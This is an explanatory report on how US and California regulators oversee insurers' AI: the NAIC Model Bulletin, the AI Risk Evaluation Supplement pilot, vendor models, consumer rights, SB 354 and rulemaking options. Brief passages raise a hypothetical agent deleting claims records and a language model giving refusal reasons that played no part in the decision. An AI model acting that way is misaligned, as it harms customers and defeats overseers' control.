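An insurer can tell an examiner how often its reviewers overrode a fraud score only if it decided beforehand to record the overrides. An AI governance program sets out which AI systems the company has, who approves them, how employees test them and what records they keep. The most widely used American standard for these programs is the Model Bulletin, guidance on insurers' use of AI that the NAIC issued in December 2023 for states to adopt.

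### The Model Bulletin

By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted the bulletin (Mills, 2026, *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026*). California does not appear to be one of them. A law firm's summary on JD Supra, written when fewer than a dozen states had adopted the bulletin, lists California with Colorado, New York and Texas as states that took their own approach. California's was Bulletin 2022-5, in which it told insurers to check their tools before using them but did not set out a governance program.

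The Model Bulletin still affects most large insurers in California, because they also operate in states that have adopted it and are unlikely to run a separate program for each state. An insurer that sells only in California may have no written program, and no general California rule requires one.

States adopt the bulletin with small changes. For example, the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025) and the New Jersey Department of Banking and Insurance's bulletin of the same title differ mainly in the state laws they cite on unfair trade practices, claims, rates, corporate governance and examinations. Their guidance is almost word for word the same, so an insurer can write one program for both states.

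Both departments expect every insurer to maintain a written program for AI systems that make or support regulated decisions. They read their existing laws as requiring, at a minimum, that those decisions not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory". Taken literally, this standard is very demanding, since every model makes some inaccurate predictions. In practice an insurer would probably have to show that it keeps errors low and corrects the ones it finds.

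### From inventory to records

A program depends on an inventory of the company's systems. For the roof-scoring tool, a useful entry would list the vendor, the version, the decisions it affects, the data it uses and the employee in charge of it. The main difficulty is making sure no systems are left out, as the long dispute over whether State Farm had any claims-screening tools suggests. A company can look for missing systems by comparing the inventory with its software invoices, though this won't catch features that vendors add in updates.

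The insurer then ranks the systems by risk so it can put more effort into those that could do more harm. The bulletin lists five considerations: the nature of the decision, the possible harm to consumers, how much people are involved in the final decision, how well the insurer can explain the outcome, and how much it relies on third parties. A chatbot that gives out office hours would rank low, and a tool that predicts when a patient should leave a nursing home would rank high.

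The ranking depends on whether the insurer takes its safeguards into account. Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. An insurer might rate its fraud tool high on inherent risk but low on residual risk because an investigator reviews every flag. The low rating assumes that investigators catch the tool's mistakes, but the experiments with radiologists suggest they may not.

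The insurer has to validate a system both before and after it goes into use, checking that it works for its intended purpose. One method in the bulletin is to compare a model's performance on data held back during development with its performance in actual use. For example, if a model that assesses roofs from photographs wrongly flagged 5% of sound roofs in testing, but inspectors find that it wrongly flags 9% in use, the test photographs probably did not resemble the houses the company insures.

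A model can also get worse after passing its tests. The bulletin calls this model drift and attributes it to differences between the data used to train the model and the data it now receives. Analysts often look for it with the population stability index, which compares the distribution of scores at two dates:

index = Σ (share now − share before) × ln(share now ÷ share before)

Suppose that when the insurer validated its roof model, 20% of houses scored below 40, 30% scored from 40 to 69, and 50% scored 70 or more. A year later the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The index is 0.139 + 0 + 0.102, or about 0.24. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 deserves investigation and one above 0.25 is a major shift.

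The index doesn't show the cause. A hailstorm may have damaged the roofs, in which case the model is working, or the vendor may have changed the software. The index can also miss serious drift. If building costs rise by 25% and a repair-estimating model keeps using the old prices, its estimates will be 20% too low, but their distribution won't change and the index will stay near zero. The insurer therefore also has to compare predictions with actual repair bills.

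Someone also needs the authority to act on a bad result. The bulletin gives responsibility for the program to senior managers who answer to the board or one of its committees, and suggests committees of actuaries, data scientists, underwriters, claims staff and lawyers. It does not ask the insurer to name one responsible officer for each system. Committees add useful expertise, but an examiner should still ask which person can switch a system off outside business hours.

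Finally, the insurer has to keep records of all this. In an investigation, regulators may ask for the written program, training materials, the sources of a model's data, and documents on validation and drift. They can ask about a system even if the insurer has no written program.

Edin Imsirovic of the rating company AM Best told an NAIC working group in August that two insurers with the same written policy can govern AI very differently. According to the minutes in the NAIC's meeting materials (2026), Imsirovic regards a monitoring dashboard that never leads to changes as weak evidence of control. Better evidence would be that the company adjusted a cutoff, limited a model's use or added human review after finding a problem. Imsirovic also said that insurers most consistently answered questions about governance by saying that a human is in the loop, and that most of these answers came in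 conversation, with little documentation. California's survey may well collect many answers that cite human involvement with little documentation.

### Generative AI and software that acts

On December 1, 2026, the Society of Actuaries' research institute and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, released the first report of their Foresight Project, on AI and the future of the actuarial profession (Society of Actuaries 2026). Rosanes reports that governance is lagging as actuaries adopt AI more quickly. The research is exploratory, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is among insurers. It also focuses on actuaries, who work mainly on prices, reserves and financial risk, so it may not apply to claims departments or utilization review.

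The study's main finding, that generative AI strains controls built for models with repeatable output, is plausible because validation often relies on repetition. Suppose a language model summarizes a patient's notes and leaves out the physical therapy in 5% of its attempts. A tester who runs the file once has a 5% chance of seeing the mistake. The chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is:

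1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 64% for 20 runs and 95% for 60. One error-free summary is therefore almost no evidence that the system is reliable, whereas one run of a conventional pricing model shows the price it will always produce for that customer.

The Model Bulletin has the same weakness. It defines generative AI, but its most detailed guidance on inventories, documentation and drift is about predictive models. An insurer could follow that guidance closely without deciding how many times to test an AI-generated summary.

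Agentic AI carries out a series of steps toward a goal without waiting for a person at each one. An agent might read a claim, order an inspection and issue a payment. Controls have to cover what the agent can access, whether the company logs its actions, and whether anyone can stop or reverse them. At the August meeting, Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada contrasted a chatbot that misinforms a customer, an error an employee can correct, with an agent that permanently deletes the company's claims records to free up storage.

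Imsirovic said agentic AI in insurance was still mostly in early pilots, but cited research by the UK AI Security Institute on how fast such software is spreading elsewhere. In a review of more than 177,000 agent tools, the share of usage involving tools that change something in an outside system rose from about a quarter to 65% in 16 months. The number of servers that could execute payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year.

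Imsirovic also described an experiment in which the institute gave AI models ten times the computing budget for simulated cyberattacks. Their performance improved by 59% with no retraining. An insurer can therefore change a model's risk after approving it by giving it more time, better tools or wider permissions. An inventory that records only the model's name and version would not show the change.

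### The AI Risk Evaluation Supplement

The Model Bulletin describes what regulators may ask insurers about, and the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement contains questions on those topics that examiners can send. The NAIC renamed the supplement, previously called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, to reduce confusion about its purpose. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains that the supplement is not a certification, a rating system or a new law.

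Version 5.0 of the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* has four parts. Regulators choose which insurers to question under their existing examination handbooks and can drop any questions they don't need. They would usually send Exhibit A first and stop there if the insurer's use of AI is limited or outside the subject of the examination.

In Exhibit A, the insurer reports how many AI systems it uses, and how many it introduced recently, in each of 12 business areas, from marketing to reinsurance, plus a catch-all category. It also counts the models that directly affect consumers and those that have a material financial impact, separating generalized linear models, generative or agentic AI, and other machine learning. This largely solves the problem of definitions in the NAIC's earlier surveys. The regulator can also request a full inventory with a risk level for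 each model.

The definition of direct consumer impact could leave an important gap. It covers systems that make or suggest a decision, but not systems that only "support" a person by providing information. An insurer could classify a language model that summarizes claim files as support and leave it out of the consumer columns, even if adjusters rely heavily on its summaries. The model would still be included in the total number of systems.

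Exhibit B covers the company's governance program and comes as either a narrative or a checklist. Examiners can ask about the board's role, employee training, consumer complaints and whether independent staff test the models. For systems that affect consumers, the narrative form includes questions about whether a person is involved, how the company finds and fixes errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. The staffing question is valuable because human review changes if a company keeps it but halves the number of nurses. In the checklist, the company gives the document and page where each policy appears, which makes it harder to claim a policy that nobody has written. Neither form creates a new duty to have a program.

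Exhibit C has 15 questions about each high-risk model, including who built it, whether the insurer can modify it, what its limitations are, when it was last tested, and whether a regulator has taken action over it. The insurer sets the criteria for high risk, so one that judges its own models leniently may have few to report. Examiners can compare the models it reports with the inventory from Exhibit A.

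Exhibit D lists 24 types of data and has a row for others that the regulator specifies. The listed types include aerial images, race, crime statistics, social media, voice analysis and neighborhood demographics. The insurer describes how a model uses each type and names any vendor that supplied it. These answers could help an examiner find likely proxies for race before running a bias test. In the NAIC's collection of comments on version 2.0, one commenter suggested leaving these data elements to the NAIC's privacy working group.

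### What changed, and what the pilot showed

Hilton reports in *NAIC’s 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that insurers' trade groups heavily criticized the project before the pilot began. In December 2025, regulators expected ten companies to take part. The 12 pilot states were California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some states used the questions in an examination they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. The states could also change the questions, so even complete results would be hard to combine.

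The NAIC does not appear to have published findings about the companies in the pilot. The revisions give some idea of what regulators learned. NAIC staff list them in the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a summary of changes from version 4.0 to version 5.0:

- Exhibit A now distinguishes an AI system from the models inside it and explicitly requests an inventory, which earlier wording had only implied.
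- Exhibit B has new questions about explaining a model's decisions and overseeing models that vendors build.
- New guidance treats generalized linear models as a kind of machine learning that can also discriminate unfairly.
- New definitions cover agentic AI, direct consumer impact and materiality, while the definition of "Degree of Potential Harm to Consumers" is gone.

In September, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* described a broader scope for the pilot. The Model Bulletin already counted machine learning as AI, so the change was smaller than the headline suggests.

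The new definition of materiality could cause examiners to miss harm to customers. Materiality is the dollar amount above which an examiner's view of the insurer's financial position would change, and regulators may let the company choose the figure. In the earlier fraud example, denying every flagged claim would withhold about $7.6 million from honest customers, but an insurer with a $20 million threshold could treat the fraud tool as immaterial. The definition of inherent risk also covers economic loss and inaccurate financial reporting but doesn't mention customers. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* reports that the law firm Eversheds Sutherland noted that the evaluation tool covers financial risks as well as the consumer harm on which the Model Bulletin focuses. Examiners could avoid the problem by applying a dollar threshold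 only to the financial columns and asking about every model that affects consumers.

The NAIC planned to release version 5.0 for 30 days of public comment and version 6.0 for 14 more, then consider version 7.0 for adoption at its fall meeting. That meeting was scheduled for November 14 to 17 in Dallas (NAIC, *2026 Fall National Meeting*, 2026). It is unclear whether regulators adopted the final text there. California's examiners could use the questions either way, since the state joined the pilot before the text was final.

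### Overlap with California's survey

The department announced its own survey the day before the Dallas meeting began. Insurance Journal lists four subjects for the survey, and each has a counterpart in version 5.0.

| Subject of California's survey | Closest part of the Supplement | What the Supplement asks for |
|---|---|---|
| How insurers deploy AI | Exhibits A and D | Counts of systems and models by area of business; types of data |
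| Governance structures | Exhibit B | The written program, the board's role, testing and training |
| Third-party vendors | Exhibits B, C and D | Oversight policies, who built each model, who supplied its data |
| Effects on operations | Part of Exhibit B | Staff reductions, handling of errors, high-volume uses |

Despite the overlap, a statewide survey could reach many insurers that have never answered such questions, because the pilot was designed for a small number of companies. The NAIC's pilot plan left states free to take other action on AI (NAIC (2026)). However, much of the survey could be repetition for a California insurer that took part in the pilot.

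The Supplement addresses this by letting an insurer point to an answer it has already given to any state's insurance department, which the regulator may accept if it is still current. California could do the same in its survey. It could also copy Exhibit A's columns, so that its totals can be compared with other states', and use the longer exhibits only for insurers whose answers raise concerns.

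In another filing, insurers will have to assess how AI, climate risks and cyber threats could affect their finances. The state's new regulation on long-term solvency requires this, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026). Because that assessment concerns the company's survival, it might not cover a tool that wrongly denies a few hundred claims. But the three sets of answers should agree on basic facts, and an examiner could learn from a discrepancy, such as an insurer reporting 40 systems in one and six in another.

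### Answering for a vendor's model

The couple's insurer is responsible for the decision to decline their house, even if it doesn't know how its roof-scoring software works. Under the Model Bulletin, an insurer has to investigate a vendor and its product to make sure that decisions based on the product meet the legal standards that apply to the insurer. Otherwise, an insurer could avoid the rules on underwriting by buying its scores from a vendor.

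Insurers usually get the necessary information through the vendor contract. The bulletin suggests terms that let the insurer audit the vendor or receive reports from a qualified auditor, and that require the vendor to cooperate with regulators' inquiries. Under the bulletin, insurers are also expected to use these rights.

However, the bulletin recommends such terms only "where appropriate and available". A large insurer may be able to insist on them, but a small one that provides a tiny share of a vendor's revenue may have to accept the standard contract. Imsirovic told regulators that the rights to test a system and be notified of important updates can be much harder to obtain than other controls. A regulator could strengthen insurers' position by requiring these terms, because a vendor that refused them would then lose every customer in the state.

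An insurer can learn a lot about a vendor's software without seeing the code. Suppose it keeps photographs of 500 roofs that inspectors have found to be sound, along with the vendor's scores for them. The old version of the software flagged 25 of these roofs. After an update, the insurer submits the same photographs and the new version flags 40, an increase from 5% to 8%. At those rates, the update would flag 270 more of the 9,000 sound roofs in the earlier example. If the insurer knew about the update and its license allowed the test, it could then stop declining houses automatically until the vendor fixed the problem.

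Such a test doesn't reveal what information went into the score. A vendor might combine the photograph with neighborhood demographics, and the insurer could list this in Exhibit D only if the vendor disclosed it. An insurer can detect some hidden influences by comparing scores for similar roofs in different neighborhoods, but roofs that look alike may differ in age, so the comparison is rarely conclusive.

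Vendors can reasonably object to full disclosure. A competitor could copy a model that took years to build, and publishing the rules of a fraud detector would help people evade it. The argument about evasion is weaker for a roof score, since a homeowner who learns that missing shingles lower the score may replace them. The Model Bulletin calls for both transparency and the protection of trade secrets but doesn't explain how to settle a conflict between them.

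One compromise is to show the details only to regulators. The court made a similar compromise in the UnitedHealth case, where its order left out nH Predict's source code. The Supplement offers confidentiality only as far as the law of the state asking the questions allows. In Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, lawyers advise insurers not to assume that protection is automatic and to identify the law that provides it before they answer. A vendor could reasonably want the same assurance before giving an insurer anything to pass on.

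Consumer advocates can object to confidential review because outside experts can't properly challenge a rate under Proposition 103 if only the department sees the model behind it. Insurers can argue that it is unfair to punish them for a defect that the vendor hid. Advocates would reply that the insurer chose the product and profits from it, while the customer had no say and may not know the vendor's name. This is a good argument for keeping the insurer responsible to the customer and letting it recover its losses from the vendor.

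Regulators could also deal with vendors directly. The NAIC has a working group on third-party data and models, and its staff refer to a Third Party Registration Framework in their notes on version 5.0. Registration could let a regulator examine a widely used model once instead of asking 50 insurers to describe it secondhand. But insurers might treat a registered product as approved and stop testing it on their own customers, whose houses may differ from those the vendor used.

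Direct oversight would be most useful where many insurers depend on the same product. Suppose the couple's roof is sound and they apply to three insurers, each with a separate tool that wrongly flags 5% of sound roofs. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three tools flag the house is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If all three insurers buy the same score, the chance is one in 20. Among 9,000 households with sound roofs, about one would be refused by all three insurers in the first case, and 450 in the second. Each insurer would see only its own 5% error rate and might find it acceptable. The department could identify products that many insurers share if its survey asks insurers to name their vendors and report how many California policies each product affects.

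## What consumers are told and how their data may be used

If three insurers turn down a homeowner because of the same faulty score, the homeowner may not realize that the refusals have a common cause. California law provides some ways to find out, but the Legislature wrote most of them in 1980, long before insurers could grade a roof with software.

### From a refusal to a corrected record

Suppose the homeowner's roof is sound, but a shadow in the vendor's aerial photograph lowers its score from 41 to 39, below the insurer's cutoff of 40, and the insurer declines coverage. That refusal is an adverse underwriting decision under the Insurance Information and Privacy Protection Act, part of the state's Insurance Code. According to the text published by California Legislative Information, an insurer must give specific reasons in writing when it declines home coverage, along with a summary of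 the applicant's rights. If the homeowner only inquired by phone, the insurer may give its reasons orally.

The act doesn't define "specific". A letter that cites the condition of the roof gives a reason, but the consumer wouldn't learn from it that the insurer relied on a photograph and a score.

The homeowner can learn more by writing to the insurer within 90 business days. The insurer then has 21 business days to supply the items of personal information behind its reasons, and the names and addresses of the institutions they came from, which could include the vendor. However, the act defines personal information as information that allows judgments about someone's character, finances, health "or any other personal characteristics", and it doesn't settle whether the score qualifies. An insurer could argue that missing shingles are a fact about a building. The homeowner could answer that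 the insurer filed the score under their name and used it to decide whether to accept them.

Consumers also have a general right to see and copy their recorded personal information within 30 business days of a written request. If the record is coded, the insurer must supply an accurate plain-language translation. This could help consumers understand a score, since "39" means little without the scale and the cutoff.

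If the homeowner disputes the record, the insurer has another 30 business days to correct it or explain its refusal. After a refusal, the homeowner can file a statement, which the insurer must keep with the disputed record and make available to anyone who reviews that record. But the insurer doesn't have to reconsider the application after correcting the record, and the homeowner has no right to have a person look at the photograph.

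The homeowner can apply elsewhere, and the next insurer is not allowed to turn them down just because the first one did. But it may still rely on the facts behind the first refusal, so this rule does little to protect them if both insurers buy the same score. Getting the supporting information and then a correction can take 51 business days, or about ten weeks, which is too long for a buyer whose mortgage lender wants proof of insurance before the sale closes.

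These rights are weaker if the insurer agrees to cover the house but charges more. A higher rate counts as an adverse decision only if the insurer based it on information that differs from what the applicant supplied. If the homeowner described the roof as good and the vendor scored it as poor, the insurer must explain the increase. If the application didn't ask about the roof, it is less clear whether the insurer must explain.

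If an insurer refuses an applicant or charges more because of a consumer report, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to identify the company that supplied the report and tell the applicant how to get a free copy and dispute errors. The reporting company generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and must correct or delete information it can't verify.

A consumer report must concern a person's credit, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of living. A person's insurance claims history usually qualifies, but a report on a roof may not. Even when the law applies, the free copy doesn't have to include risk scores, so an applicant might see the claims in the report but not the score a company calculated from them.

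| What the homeowner wants | California's insurance privacy act | Fair Credit Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the refusal | Yes | Yes, if a consumer report contributed |
| Specific reasons | Yes, in writing for home policies | No |
| The underlying data | Yes, if it counts as personal information | A free copy of the report, possibly without the score |
| Correction | Yes, or an explanation of why not | Yes, after an investigation by the reporting company |
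| A new decision or human review | No | No |
| Notice that the insurer used AI | No | No |

The California act's access and correction rights exclude information that an insurer collects in connection with a claim, which would include a fraud score. The claims regulations require insurers to give written reasons for a denial, but they don't give customers access to the score.

### Why the rules on automated decisions miss insurance

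The insurance law does not provide for human review, though California's general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), might seem to. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) give rights to people affected by automated decisions. Businesses must comply with those provisions by January 1, 2027.

A business that uses automated technology for a "significant decision" must tell people beforehand and let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. That reviewer must consider any information the consumer sends. In such an appeal, the homeowner could send a photograph taken from a ladder, and the reviewer could see that the dark patch was a shadow. After a decision, people can also ask how the system processed their information and how the business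 used the result.

However, the final definition of a significant decision covers only financial or lending services, housing, education, employment and healthcare services, and does not mention insurance. "Financial or lending services" means loans, money transfers, bank accounts, check cashing and installment payment plans. Housing means the building itself. The homeowner could argue that a buyer who can't get insurance often can't get a mortgage, and so loses the house, but that stretches a rule about providing or denying housing.

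The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed its rules before adopting them. Its November 2024 draft had listed insurance among the "significant decisions". The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) confirms that it changed the definition of that term after public comments.

Even if the definition did include insurance, the CCPA wouldn't cover most of an insurer's data on its applicants. *Don't Be Spooked by 2026 Privacy Compliance Regulations*, from the law firm Hinshaw, explains that insurers large enough to meet the CCPA's thresholds must follow it only for personal information that the Insurance Code and its privacy act don't cover. That could include the browsing history of someone who visits an insurer's website but never applies. Similarly, *California SB 354*, from the law firm Faegre Drinker, says that other states' privacy laws all contain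 exemptions, tied to a federal financial privacy law, that exclude most information insurers hold.

From January, an insurer that lets software reject job applicants will have to offer them an opt-out or, in some cases, show that the software works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. These rules don't require either step when the insurer lets software reject homeowners for coverage.

The agency's definition of human involvement could still help the insurance department. Under it, a reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An underwriter who approves 200 refusals a day without opening a photograph would not meet the definition, although the insurer could truthfully report that a person makes every decision.

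### SB 354 and the use of customers' data

California has passed SB 354 to replace the 1980 act. State Senator Monique Limón wrote the bill and Lara sponsored it, according to Insurance Journal's *California Bill Seeks to Beef up Consumer Privacy Protections for Insurance* (2025). LegiScan's *CA SB354* lists the final votes as 59 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 10 in the Senate. The governor signed it on September 27, 2026, but the homeowner has only the older rights until its main provisions take effect on July 1, 2028.

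The text in GovBuddy's *SB 354* (2026), a legislative tracking page, would help the homeowner. Personal information will include anything someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or household, including visual information. A roof score tied to an address should therefore qualify more easily, although the definition excludes some publicly available information. Insurers will have to acknowledge access requests within five business days and can't charge for them. They must have good cause to refuse to correct a record and be ready to show it to the commissioner.

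SB 354 hardly changes the duty to give reasons for a refusal, and it includes no right to human review and no duty to tell customers about the use of AI. Customers will gain access to claims information once the claim is final, but insurers won't have to disclose information about detecting or preventing fraud, so honest customers may still never learn that a fraud score delayed their claims.

The commissioner will be able to impose penalties of at least $5,000 per violation, up to a total of $1 million. If an insurer fails to explain a refusal, the homeowner can ask a court to order it to comply, but can't sue for damages over the missing explanation.

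SB 354 also limits how insurers use data. The 1980 act mainly restricts disclosure to others, but the new law requires an insurer's own use of personal information to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to a permitted purpose. It bans the sale of customers' information and requires consent before an insurer shares it for research or some kinds of marketing.

But the permitted purposes include developing pricing models, testing underwriting algorithms and "customer lifetime value modeling", which usually means predicting how much profit a customer will bring. Customers can't opt out of uses that are reasonably necessary for an insurance transaction, and the law's definition of a transaction includes actuarial studies for these purposes. So an insurer could apparently use the homeowner's records to build a model without asking. The work must still comply with Proposition 103 and the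 laws against unfair discrimination.

There is a good statistical argument for not allowing an opt-out here. If customers with many claims withdrew their records more often than others, the model would underestimate losses and the insurer might set prices too low. This argument is much weaker for lifetime value modeling, because an insurer can estimate a customer's risk without predicting their profitability.

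Vendors will have to limit their use of customers' information to what their contracts with insurers allow. However, the definition of a service provider excludes data brokers that register under another California law. A company that sells ready-made scores might therefore avoid some of these duties, although the insurer would still have to answer the homeowner's request.

The American Agents Alliance objected in its *SB 354 Update* (2026) that the bill would put unnecessary compliance demands on independent agencies. The final version exempts agents from some duties if they use a customer's information only to find or service coverage and meet certain other conditions. This addresses part of the objection, but agents must still give notices and keep records.

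### Telling customers that an insurer used AI

An insurer can be transparent by telling customers that it used AI, explaining a particular decision, or disclosing the model to a regulator, and it can do any one of these without the others. A notice would have told the homeowner that software graded the roof, and given them a reason to ask for the photograph. Such notices could also make complaints a better guide to problems with AI.

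One objection to a notice is that customers won't read it. Insurance applications already come with long privacy notices, which the Legislature described in SB 354 as "confusing and uninformative". If the definition of AI were broad, nearly every policy would carry the same sentence, and customers would learn to skip it. Objections based on trade secrets and fraud are weaker, because a notice reveals almost nothing about how a model works.

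Insurers can address this by putting a specific notice in the refusal letter, which the customer has a strong reason to read. A homeowner who reads "We declined your application because software rated your roof as poor from a photograph taken on March 3" knows what to check, whereas "We may use AI to improve our services" gives them nothing to act on. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules similarly bar businesses from describing their purpose in generic terms. A notice at the time of application is still useful for people whom the insurer accepts at a higher price, since they may never receive a refusal letter.

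After the department's earlier workshop on algorithms, Steve Young, general counsel of the insurance agents' association IIABCal, thought it highly likely that the department would propose new disclosure and training requirements. The association was concerned that the department or insurers might put too much of the work on agents.

### Explaining a particular decision

An explanation lets the homeowner correct a mistake, repair a real defect or challenge an unlawful reason. Insurers object that detailed explanations could reveal trade secrets. For example, if a score is a starting value plus a weighted sum of ten facts, a competitor could calculate the starting value and all ten weights from 11 sufficiently different letters that each listed every fact and the exact score. But a letter that gives only the main reasons and the homeowner's own data reveals far less and is usually enough to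 find a mistake.

Insurers also worry that explanations will help dishonest customers avoid detection, a more serious concern for fraud models than for roof scores. Existing law partly reflects this difference. An insurer explaining an adverse underwriting decision may withhold some claims-related information if it reasonably suspects fraud, based on specific information that the commissioner can review. The privacy agency's rules also let businesses withhold trade secrets and details that would help people commit fraud. Unless a regulator checks, an insurer could call almost anything a trade secret.

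### Why the stated reasons can mislead

Even an honest insurer may struggle to explain a complex model's decision. One cause is that facts can matter in combination. Imagine a model that gives a house these scores, with 40 as the minimum for coverage:

| | Brush cleared | Brush close to the house |
|---|---|---|
| New roof | 80 | 75 |
| Old roof | 75 | 35 |

A house with an old roof and nearby brush scores 35, so the insurer declines it. The letter might list the old roof as the reason. That would be accurate, since a new roof would raise the score to 75, but clearing the brush would raise it just as much. A homeowner who relied on the letter could replace the roof and spend thousands of dollars more than necessary.

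Shapley values, a common method for dividing responsibility, average each fact's effect over every order in which an analyst could add the facts. The score starts at 80, and adding the old roof lowers it by 5 points if the roof comes first and by 40 if it comes after the brush. The average is 22.5 points for the roof and the same for the brush. These values add up to the 45-point drop, but changing one fact never moves the score by 22.5 points, so they are a poor guide to what the homeowner should do.

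The reasons also depend on what the home is compared with. If a model subtracts one point for each year of a roof's age, a 20-year-old roof lowers the score by 20 points compared with a new roof, but by nothing compared with an average roof that is also 20 years old. Two insurers with identical models could therefore give the same homeowner different main reasons.

The explanation a consumer receives can also depend on which model the insurer happened to build. If old roofs are nearly always on old houses in the insurer's data, one model may rely on the roof's age and an equally accurate one on the year of construction, and neither is necessarily the cause of the losses. A letter that cites location may describe the model accurately without showing whether location is a proxy for race.

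An explanation can also accurately describe a model's finding when the finding is wrong. In the homeowner's case, "missing shingles" would correctly report what the software detected, but the shingles are there. The photograph would be more useful than a better explanation of the model.

A language model that writes a refusal letter from a score and a list of facts can give a convincing reason that had no effect on the decision. An insurer can check for this by changing the stated fact and running the scoring model again. If the house still fails, that fact was not enough to explain the refusal. This check would not reveal a cheaper remedy that the letter left out, such as clearing the brush, so the insurer should also test other changes the homeowner could make.

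### Disclosing the model to the regulator

A homeowner can show that their own roof is sound, but they can't tell from a single explanation whether the software makes more mistakes in some neighborhoods. A regulator with access to the model and its results for thousands of houses can check for this, and can also check whether the reasons in an insurer's letters match what its model does.

Insurers' main objection is again that their trade secrets might leak. SB 354 partly addresses this by requiring confidentiality for information that companies give the commissioner under the new privacy law. Outsiders can't obtain it from the commissioner through a public records request or a subpoena, but the commissioner may publish material to support a legal or regulatory action. This protection starts in 2028 and applies only to information provided under that law, so it doesn't automatically cover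 answers to the AI survey.

Confidential review would not satisfy consumer advocates. Consumer Watchdog argues that letting insurers set prices with "secret algorithms" will lead to discrimination and higher prices. The department could address part of this concern by publishing error rates, the number of decisions that insurers reversed and the results of bias tests, without publishing the models. Outside experts could then see whether a system performs badly, but would have trouble working out why.

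Insurers may be justified in keeping some details from customers, especially about fraud, if the regulator can see them. But the regulator's access is a poor substitute for a clear refusal letter, because an examiner who reviews the insurer two years later can't help a homeowner get coverage this month.

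## How the answers could become binding rules

A California homeowner whose insurer turns them down over a faulty roof score can't insist that a person look at the photograph of the roof. The survey and workshop won't change that unless the department acts on what it learns, and some of its options are much more binding on insurers than others.

### The department's options

The department might take no further action. Its earlier survey on automated decision tools doesn't appear to have led to a regulation. Insurers would still have to follow the laws on rates, claims, medical reviews and unfair discrimination, which apply whether or not they use software.

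The California Department of Insurance could issue another bulletin, like the one in 2022 that told insurers to check their tools before using them. A bulletin needs no hearing or outside approval, but it can only explain existing law. California prohibits "underground regulations", general rules that an agency applies without formally adopting them. The California Office of Administrative Law (OAL) reviews other state agencies' rules. Its *Why do agencies adopt regulations?* explains that agencies usually have to adopt regulations to avoid creating underground ones.

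The department could safely write in a bulletin that the ban on unfair discrimination covers decisions by software. But if it told every insurer to compare approval rates by estimated race each quarter and correct any gap above five percentage points, an insurer could argue that this was a new rule and ask a court to declare it invalid. An insurer could make the same argument if California issued the NAIC's Model Bulletin, because no general California rule requires the written AI program that the bulletin calls for.

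The commissioner could also enforce existing law against a particular insurer. If the survey led examiners to software that regularly undervalued water damage, the department could seek penalties under the claims regulations without proving anything about AI in general. Rohit Chopra, who heads California's Business and Consumer Services Agency, has recommended this approach for technology companies. He said in November that there is "no AI exception" to state licensing rules and that the agency was considering taking violators to court, according to a Reuters report by Schroeder (2026). Chopra has no authority over the insurance department. Enforcement is also a limited way to make policy, since a case binds only one company and usually begins after customers have lost money.

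A regulation would bind every insurer it covers, but the commissioner can issue one only if a statute authorizes it. In 2017, insurers challenged a regulation on how they estimate the cost of rebuilding a home, and the California Supreme Court held in *Association of California Insurance Companies v. Jones* that the commissioner's power over unfair practices was broad enough to support it. A regulation on refusal letters would probably be upheld, because state law already requires insurers to give specific reasons and the department would be defining "specific". A regulation creating a right to human review would be harder to defend, because no statute gives homeowners a similar right.

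The Legislature could create that right, let customers sue, or give the department direct power over vendors. But the commissioner doesn't control the votes a bill needs. A bill that changed Proposition 103 would need a two-thirds vote in each house and would have to further the measure's purposes, unless voters approved it. Laws can also take a long time to go into effect. The 2024 law on medical reviews took effect about three months after the governor signed it, but most of the new insurance privacy law takes effect 21 months after signing.

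| Option | Would it create a new duty? | Who decides | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further action | No | Commissioner | None |
| Bulletin | No, it explains existing duties | Commissioner | Weeks or months |
| Enforcement case | No, it applies existing duties to one insurer | Commissioner, then judges if the insurer contests it | Months or years |
| Regulation | Yes, within the limits of existing statutes | Commissioner, usually with OAL review | About a year |
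| Statute | Yes, including new rights and powers | Legislature and governor | Often a year or more |

### From a workshop to a regulation

The December 15 workshop does not begin California's formal rulemaking procedure, which starts when an agency publishes a notice of proposed action in a weekly state register. Before then, the agency generally decides whether to consult the public. If a proposal is large or complex, the agency must involve the people the rules would affect, but neither the Office of Administrative Law nor the courts can review whether it did.

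The California Department of Insurance told participants in an earlier workshop on insurers' long-term solvency that their comments would not enter the record of any later rulemaking and that it did not have to respond to them (*Invitation to Prenotice Public Discussion on Long-Term Solvency Planning*, 2025). Anyone who wanted a response had to submit the comments again after the formal notice. If the AI workshop has the same terms, a consumer group that presents evidence on December 15 would also have to resubmit it to get a response.

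People at the solvency workshop also had a draft regulation to criticize. The AI workshop has no draft, so speakers can influence whether the department proposes anything and what it proposes, but they will have trouble giving useful comments on wording or cost.

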